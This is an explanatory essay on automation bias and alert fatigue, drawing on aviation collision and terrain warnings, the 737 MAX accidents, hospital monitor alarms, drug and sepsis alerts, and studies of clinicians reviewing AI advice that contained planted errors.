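If pilots respond late or weakly, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre for them. Airbus introduced this on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. The pilots no longer have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they watch it and can disconnect the autopilot. This should help most with the slow and gentle responses that made up 63 per cent of the Boston sample.

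Automating the response to an advisory does less to prevent deliberate disobedience. To follow the controller, the Tupolev crew took over pitch control from the autopilot in the same second as the advisory, so an automatic climb might never have begun. One reason to keep the crew's veto is that, as Kuchar and Drumm point out, TCAS has no information about dangerous weather, high ground or aircraft without transponders.

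### Warnings of high ground

American regulators began requiring ground proximity warning systems on airliners in the 1970s, after crews had flown many undamaged aircraft into the ground. The early systems measured the distance to the ground directly below, so they could not detect a cliff ahead. They also gave false alarms, for instance when an aircraft on a normal approach crossed a hill, and some pilots came to distrust them. In 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 crashed near Madrid, killing 181 people. Spanish investigators listed the crew's failure to respond properly to the ground warning as a contributing factor.

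Newer systems, which airlines began to install in the 1990s, compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. They give earlier warnings and fewer false ones. The standard response to "pull up" is to apply full power and climb at once, as steeply as the aircraft safely can. Airline procedures commonly allow an exception in daylight and clear weather, if the pilots can see for certain that there is no danger.

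This rule exists because a needless climb does little harm and the crew has no time to check the alert. It does not depend on coordination, since terrain does not move. The exception is also safer than it would be for TCAS, where pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak in cloud, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the first terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact and six more followed. The captain, who had been talking to a potential customer's representative, assumed that the terrain database was faulty and silenced the system. The investigators' simulation showed that the crew could have avoided the crash by starting to climb within 24 seconds of the first warning.

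The captain treated the supposed database fault as a broken leg, Meehl's term for a fact that justifies overruling a formula. But he had not verified the fault, and in cloud he could not see whether a mountain was ahead. Even if he had thought a fault 99 per cent likely, the remaining 1 per cent chance that the alert was right would have justified a climb, which would only have used a little fuel and interrupted the demonstration.

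The crew had no way of knowing that they had 24 seconds, which may have been enough to check a chart. Climbing first would have given them more time, and they could have looked for a database fault afterwards.

### When one fault sets off several alerts

Crews can follow a rule to obey alerts only if they can tell which alert to obey. The crews could not tell in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

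The same readings made the control column shake, the standard warning of a stall, and set off alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but these aircraft were not stalling, and doing so would have added to the danger. The crews needed to counter the nose-down movement and cut the power to the motor that caused it. That step was in a checklist for runaway trim, but no alert directed them to it.

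In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's design assumption that pilots would recognise an unintended activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so pilots did not have to deal with the other alerts at the same time. A congressional inquiry later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator.

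On the flight before the Indonesian accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely. One crew's success did not mean that designers could count on every crew to solve the problem within seconds. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider all the alerts a failure could produce, and that designers develop tools to help pilots decide which response comes first.

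### When the system gives no instruction

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's crew had heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory followed because TCAS does not issue one below about 1,000 feet. The collision happened at about 300 feet. The helicopter had no TCAS.

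The crew therefore had no instruction to obey. Pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, because it does not indicate which way to go and a guess could bring the aircraft closer together. A conflict alert had also sounded in the control tower. The controller was relying on the helicopter crew to see the jet and stay clear of it. They had said they had it in sight, but may have been looking at another aircraft.

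Kuchar and Drumm explain that the altitude limit reduces needless alerts when pilots are busy landing, and helps to prevent advisories that conflict with hazards on the ground. A needless manoeuvre is more dangerous at 300 feet than at 36,000, and a descent may be impossible. But the limit also removes protection where aircraft fly close together.

In its final report, from early 2026, the NTSB recommends that the FAA require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and alerts pilots audibly. It also asks the FAA to study whether the successor to TCAS can give alerts at lower altitudes. An audible traffic alert could warn pilots earlier, but it would not replace a coordinated instruction, because pilots would still have to decide what to do.

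### What makes obedience the right rule

Obeying an alert is easiest to justify when most alerts are true, a needless response does little harm and there is no time to check. TCAS clearly meets the last two conditions at cruising altitude. Whether it meets the first depends on what counts as a true alert. Most advisories occur when two aircraft really are close and converging, but very few of those aircraft would have collided.

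By a rough calculation, very few advisories concern aircraft that would otherwise collide. Kuchar and Drumm put the worldwide rate for jets at about one collision in 100 million flight hours. At the Boston rate of one advisory every 116 hours, that is about 860,000 advisories for each collision. Even if TCAS had prevented 99 collisions for every one that happened, only about 1 advisory in 8,600 would have concerned a potential collision. In Europe, where advisories were about a tenth as frequent, the figure would be nearer 1 in 900.

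By the formula from the gas detector example, obeying is still right at the Boston rate if a collision is at least 8,600 times as harmful as a needless climb or descent. That ratio is plausible when a collision can kill hundreds of people and the manoeuvre is gentle and lasts less than a minute. Obeying can therefore be right even when the alert's predictive value is low, although the predictive value affects whether pilots will obey. Kuchar and Drumm warn that too many needless alerts may lead pilots to distrust TCAS. One crew's distrust also endangers the people in the other aircraft.

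An engine-fire warning is different because crews usually have time to look for other signs of fire, as the pilots in Mosier's simulator could have done. Shutting down an engine is also a more serious step than climbing a few hundred feet. If crews had to obey the warning without checking it, they would make a commission error whenever it was false.

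## What happens with alarms and drug alerts in hospitals?

A single intensive care bed can produce nearly 200 audible alarms in a day, whereas airline crews can fly for many hours without a collision advisory. Nurses and doctors can't respond to every alarm at once, so they have to choose which to answer and how fast. They make similar choices about computer alerts for prescriptions and for possible sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection.

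### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

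Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. They checked each alarm against all seven tracings of the heart's electrical activity and, when necessary, against blood pressure and oxygen signals. They judged 88.8 per cent of the alarms to be false. Movement caused some of the false alarms. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can produce a tracing that looks like a lethal rhythm.

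One patient accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms. This patient's heartbeats were faint in most of the tracings but clear in one, so the monitor undercounted them. But the result doesn't depend on this patient, because even if all of their alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Some types of alarm were much more reliable than others. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, were true 68 per cent of the time. Alarms for a heart that had stopped were true 33 per cent of the time, and alarms for a slow rhythm starting in the lower heart chambers were true only 3 per cent of the time.

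Even true alarms rarely required treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, the reviewers confirmed 502. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with orders not to resuscitate.

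About 1 in 320 of the tachycardia alarms therefore signalled one of these long episodes. By the formula from the gas detector example, going to look is right if missing such an episode is more than about 320 times as harmful as a wasted walk. That rule is easier to accept for one alarm than to apply 187 times a day at every bed, because a nurse who is always checking one patient is neglecting another, which makes each wasted walk more harmful. Drew and colleagues reviewed only rhythms that had set off an alarm, so they could not say how many dangerous ones the monitors missed.

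### Which alarms do nurses answer first?

Laboratory experiments on the cry-wolf effect suggest that nurses would respond more slowly as useless alarms increase. Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, tested this by putting cameras in patients' rooms. His team classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation or should have done so. In the children's intensive care unit, 95 per cent of heart-rate alarms were correct but only 1 per cent were actionable.

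For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm sounded with no clinician there. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly to a patient whose monitor had produced many non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

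The team called this a possible sign of alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload. A nurse may respond slowly because they are busy with other patients. They may also have checked the same child several times and found a loose sensor, which makes another alarm from that sensor weak evidence of danger.

The second study was larger and could adjust for such differences. The team filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 (about 1 in 235) were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, but several other factors did.

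| Faster response | Median, minutes | Slower response | Median, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | Nurse caring for more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| Child with an earlier alarm that needed action | 5.5 | No such alarm | 10.7 |
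| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Most of these differences make sense. A lethal rhythm leaves little time, a child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again, and a parent in the room can call for a nurse. Bonafide's team thinks nurses combine such clues to judge quickly how likely the child is to be in danger. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and cites this as a sign that they were good at predicting which alarms mattered.

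That may be too generous, since it is based on at most 50 alarms. Some of those children may have been so ill that their nurses were already close by. An average can also hide a single slow response, which can kill a child.

The second study doesn't rule out alarm fatigue either. It compared heavier and lighter loads over two hours, but a habit of ignoring alarms could take years to form. Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, perhaps because they were better at judging alarms or had stopped expecting them to matter.

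Emergency department staff in Sweden also seem to sort alarms by urgency. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds, though pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't prove that anyone looked at the patient. The two busier departments had an alarm about every 30 seconds. By the study's estimates, doubling that load would add about one second to the response to a severe alarm and 25 seconds to the response to a minor one.

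### How many patients die?

In the summer of 2010, alarms sounded in an American intensive care unit when the heart rate of a 60-year-old man with a head injury rose and his blood oxygen fell. Staff did not respond for about an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He died several days later. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes the case in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 were fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

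These figures cover several kinds of alarm problem, though writers often cite them as a count of deaths from alarm fatigue. *Decreasing Inappropriate Telemetry Use via Nursing-Driven Checklist* attributes all 566 deaths to alarm fatigue and dates them to 2005–2008, but the Food and Drug Administration's figure covers alarm-related deaths in general. Among the commission's 98 events, 36 involved an alarm that someone had wrongly turned off, 30 an absent or inadequate alarm system, and 25 an alarm that people could not hear everywhere they needed to. An event could have several causes, and the commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but nurses cannot ignore an alarm that does not sound. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* mentions a patient who died after staff turned the alarms off following surgery and did not turn them on again.

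The figures are also incomplete because hospitals report most such events voluntarily, and the commission warns against drawing conclusions from them about frequency or trends. The true number of deaths is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) still relies on the same two counts, although the newer one ends in 2012.

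More recent data have the same weakness. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most common sentinel events of 2021* lists 22 reports of failures in responding to alarms. In The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), this category makes up 4 per cent of 332 reported deaths, or about 13. The commission classed ten other events, in which staff were slow to recognise or respond to a worrying heart rhythm, as delayed treatment, so the total depends partly on how each report is classified.

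### Drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's computer checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert, which the doctor can usually dismiss with a click and a short reason. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

A high override rate is a poor guide to safety unless someone checks which alerts the doctors overrode. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers judged 53 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92 per cent for allergy alerts, where the record may list a mild reaction from years ago, but 12 per cent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. In a later study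 of hospital inpatients, doctors overrode about 73 per cent of alerts, and about 60 per cent of the overrides were appropriate.

These doctors therefore judged kidney alerts badly and allergy alerts well. A general campaign to reduce overrides would push them to follow allergy alerts that were nearly always useless. Doctors may be more prone to wrongly dismiss kidney alerts because the harm builds up slowly and another doctor may be the one who sees it.

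An override can be judged inappropriate without the patient coming to harm. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overrides in intensive care, of which reviewers judged 82 per cent appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Harm was therefore more common after inappropriate overrides, though the study detected none after most of them. Appropriate overrides still preceded around two fifths of the injuries because they were so much more common.

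### The trial of a near-compulsory stop

If doctors wrongly dismiss so many alerts, a hospital could make some of them almost impossible to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia, with alerts about two drugs that are dangerous together. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, which can cause severe bleeding.

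The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the computer blocked the order. Clinicians could get around the block in exceptional cases, so the researchers called it "nearly" a hard stop. The second group worked under the hospitals' usual practice. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

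The stop changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) in the first group and to 20 of 148 (14 per cent) in the second. But the trial ended early, after about six months, because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin.

Without the stop, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of the 194 orders, so it prevented roughly 85 more. That is one harmful delay for about every 21 extra orders prevented. The stop did more good than harm only if the bleeding it prevented in those 21 patients outweighed one such delay. The trial can't show whether it did, because it mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. Four harmful delays are also too few for a precise estimate. But many of the 85 patients probably had little to gain, since a doctor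 who needs both drugs can lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often.

The two drugs in this trial really did interact, but the alerts were wrong for some patients because avoiding the interaction meant leaving an infection untreated or a clot unprevented. With an ordinary alert, the doctor is left to compare those risks, but may click past it without thinking. With the near-compulsory stop, the decision was made in advance for nearly everyone, and it was wrong for at least four patients. The measure of success had the same fault, because giving up on a needed drug counted as a correct response.

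### Sepsis alerts

A drug alert comes from information the computer already holds, such as two drug names on a list, whereas a sepsis alert is a prediction. Even experts disagree about when sepsis has begun. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three hospitals in which reviewers of patients' records agreed on the starting time in only 36 per cent of cases. Early antibiotics can save a patient with sepsis, so an alert that comes a few hours before doctors would have noticed the sepsis could be very valuable.

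Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, built a widely used model for predicting sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where about 7 per cent of patients developed sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Of the flagged stays, 12 per cent involved sepsis.

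An alert was about 1.9 times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, whereas the ratio for the invented gas detector was 99. The doctors also already knew about much of what the model caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. About 1 alert in 38 therefore pointed to a patient whose treatment was late.

One reason may be that such a model can learn from what doctors do. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order enters the record and may raise the patient's score. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay. When they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected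 by chance.

Tests of an alert's accuracy don't show whether it helps patients. The best-known study claiming that an alert does help patients is about TREWS, a machine learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. When TREWS issued an alert, a doctor or other clinician was supposed to assess the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the others.

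All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not having an alert with having none. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm promptly, and they probably did so more often when the signs of sepsis were clear. Patients with unclear signs may be more likely to die, with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients have clear signs of sepsis and 10 per cent of them die, while another 1,000 have unclear signs and 20 per cent die. The alert does not affect whether any patient dies. Doctors promptly confirm it for 800 of the clear cases and 400 of the unclear ones. Of the 1,200 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed, 160 die (13.3 per cent). Of the other 800, 140 die (17.5 per cent). Prompt confirmation therefore appears to lower the death rate by 4.2 percentage points.

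The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and for many other recorded differences, which should remove some of this effect. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how a patient looked or how busy the ward was. A ward with enough staff to confirm an alert quickly may also give better care in other ways. The findings are consistent with a real benefit, but establishing that the alert caused it would require a study in which clinicians see the alert for some patients and not for others.

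In the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched on a sepsis alert in 45 wards across five hospitals, a few wards at a time and in random order. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every ward eventually gets the alert, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. The alert used no machine learning. It appeared when a patient met two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness.

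Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with the alert than without it, after adjustment (plausible range 7 to 23 per cent). Staff were also more likely to order fluids and to test lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Those changes are a credible explanation of how the alert could have reduced deaths. However, most patients with the alert were in hospital later than most patients without it, and the trial ran through much of the Covid-19 pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alert from other changes over those months.

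About one patient in six met the alert's criteria, probably far more than had sepsis. An alert with many false alarms can still save lives if the response is as harmless as a blood test and a second look. Even the Epic model led to faster treatment in a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) in an American emergency department. Patients whose alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

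Newer studies mostly measure the speed and completeness of care. Nguyen and colleagues describe Telesepsis, a programme in five emergency departments where the share of patients who received all the recommended steps rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The programme combined automated monitoring with specialist nurses and remote consultation, so it is unclear how much the alerts contributed. The study also compared an earlier period with a later one, without randomisation.

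### A better detector that made little difference

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says, and can then explain how to do chest compressions until the ambulance comes. Researchers in Copenhagen trained a machine learning model to recognise cardiac arrests from live calls. On its own, the model detected 85 per cent of confirmed arrests, while dispatchers without it detected 77.5 per cent.

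Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether dispatchers did better if they saw the model's alerts. The model analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. For each flagged call, the computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

| Flagged calls | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
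| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The 2.6 percentage point difference was not statistically significant. The gain was small partly because the model and the dispatchers largely detected the same arrests. Among the arrests the model flagged, dispatchers who saw no alert recognised nine in ten, so the alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points.

The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest, compared with more than half of the calls that dispatchers themselves identified as arrests. A dispatcher who had heard nothing from the caller to suggest an arrest could reasonably think the alert was false. In 22 cases the alert was correct and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Doctors who see an AI system's wrong diagnosis can make the opposite mistake and abandon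 their own correct opinion.

The alert may still have helped. Each group had so few missed arrests that, by a rough calculation, the alert's effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial does show that a machine's higher sensitivity doesn't automatically carry over to the person who uses it. The benefit depends on how many true cases the machine finds that the person would have missed, and how many of those the person then accepts.

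### The overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy in UCSF's children's hospital swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole instead of one. This was four months after Drew's team recorded the alarms in UCSF's adult intensive care units, and the drug was the same one as in the Philadelphia trial. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, reconstructed the events in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

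The boy normally took one tablet, containing 160 milligrams of trimethoprim, twice a day. Because he weighed less than 40 kilograms, hospital policy required the doctor to order the dose by weight, and the calculation gave 193 milligrams. No tablet matched that dose, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the computer was still set to milligrams per kilogram. It multiplied 160 by his weight of 38.6 kilograms and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams.

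The doctor dismissed a computer alert that the dose was too high, and the pharmacist dismissed another. Both were used to alerts that did not matter, and these looked much like warnings about a slightly high dose. They also believed they had just corrected the order. A pharmacy robot then packed the tablets.

The nurse who received the tablets was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought the number was strange. But the doctor and the pharmacist had both approved the order, and when she scanned the barcodes, the computer confirmed that she had the right drug in the right amount. She gave the boy the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing for a time, but he survived.

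The doctor and the pharmacist overrode a true alert, and the nurse then made a commission error by trusting a false reassurance. The scan only compared the tablets with the order, though it felt like a cross-check. It would have given the same result whether the order was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it should not have eased her doubts about the dose. Her surprise at being asked to give one boy 38½ tablets was much better evidence. Calling the pharmacy to ask about the dose, or checking what he took at home, would have tested the order itself.

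## Does a person who checks AI advice catch its errors?

The emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen saw only an alert, which they could compare with what the caller was telling them. Many AI systems now produce a diagnosis, an estimate or a page of written advice, and their developers expect a professional to review it before anyone acts on it. Researchers test whether such review works by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, often deliberately so, and counting how many errors they miss.

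### Planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

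| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so those scores don't measure unaided skill. The drop therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice.

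Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening, because the AI in the study was wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than systems in use, and no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could make the results better or worse than they would be in practice. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, and the students in Manzey's life-support simulation caught more wrong diagnoses if they had seen the aid fail early. Radiologists using a system that is nearly always right may catch a smaller share of its errors, though it would also make fewer of them.

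AI advice can also lead to omission errors, in which people miss something because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

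The source of the advice may matter less than the name "automation bias" suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about as much with either label.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

People might catch more errors if they understood how AI systems fail. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of physicians with access to ChatGPT. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and each worked through six fictitious cases. According to NEJM Clinician, they could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70 per cent did. One group received its suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three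 of the six cases.

Physicians in the group whose AI advice contained errors scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those in the group with error-free advice, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Some physicians in the first group never consulted the model, so the drop among those who read the errors was probably larger. But part of the gap may again exist because correct advice helped the other group.

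The trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. It included no untrained physicians for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the course helped, if at all.

People can also sense that advice is poor and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health workers, 59 of them nurses, each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average, yet accepted 374 of 748 (50 per cent). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16 per cent).

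Overall, the participants made the right choice 66 per cent of the time. Someone who rejected all the advice would have been right 52 per cent of the time, so the participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check whether they held professional licences. Most were nurses judging diagnoses that in practice a physician might make.

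### Dermatologists who kept their own opinion

Those experiments suggest that people accept too much AI advice, but a larger study found the reverse. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 sets of skin images to each of 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists classified each lesion as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers controlled which advice was correct.

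When dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. Accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point with the AI's advice. More experienced dermatologists followed the advice less.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran a similar test with very different results. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers and the textbook and guideline passages it cited in support. Any wrong answers from the system were its own. The table compares the two studies, and its last row is calculated from their published counts.

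| | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 82 of 569 (14%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Change in accuracy with AI advice | +1 point | +12 points |
| Change if doctors had always followed the AI | +15 points | +17 points |

By the usual definition, Chanda's physicians showed more automation bias than Küper's dermatologists, since they gave up correct answers at more than twice the rate. They also benefited far more from the AI. In both studies, the doctors missed more correct answers by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Küper's dermatologists rejected correct advice 1,245 times when their own answer was wrong, and followed wrong advice 82 times when their own answer was right. For Chanda's physicians, the numbers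 were 61 and 17.

This does not prove that doctors should always follow such a system. The counts give every error equal weight, although calling a melanoma benign is usually worse than removing a harmless mole. The doctors also did not know how accurate the AI was, and someone who suspects a new system is unreliable has good reason to keep their own opinion until they have seen it tested.

### Citations, heat maps and other reasons

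Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. The physicians' judgements were closely linked to whether they followed the advice.

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

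When wrong advice seemed well supported, the physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think a cited passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified even if it doesn't show that the answer is correct. They think such a citation may be more dangerous than none.

The same counts also show that the physicians were usually right to follow the AI when a citation seemed to support it. In the disagreements shown in the table, the AI was right in 121 of 144 such cases (84 per cent), and following it led to 93 corrections and 15 correct answers lost. Where no citation seemed to support it, the AI was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67 per cent), but the physicians followed it in only 19. They treated a weak citation as stronger evidence against the answer than it was.

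These figures can't show that citations cause people to follow advice. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more inclined to see support for it in the passages. No group saw the answers without citations, and the figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

Results for other kinds of explanation have also been disappointing. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of an AI model that was systematically biased in some cases. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points in what appears to be the same study. Visual explanations of the model's predictions did not remove the harm, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI CONSILIUM*.

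*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's output. Ninety-four radiographers and students looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They saw a heat map, then the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well on its laboratory test set but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The feedback improved participants' accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students were reading X-rays that showed an abnormality.

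A heat map could in principle expose an error by highlighting an irrelevant part of the image. But the viewer would have to know which part is relevant to notice, and may then not need the heat map. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. They can change when the image changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction.

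### Why fluent text is harder to check than an alarm

A low-oxygen alarm signals one problem, which a nurse can check by looking at the probe and the patient. A written diagnosis may contain a dozen claims, each with a reason attached. Checking it properly takes much the same work as making the diagnosis, because the doctor has to go back to the patient's history and test results, consider which other diseases would fit, and decide which is most likely.

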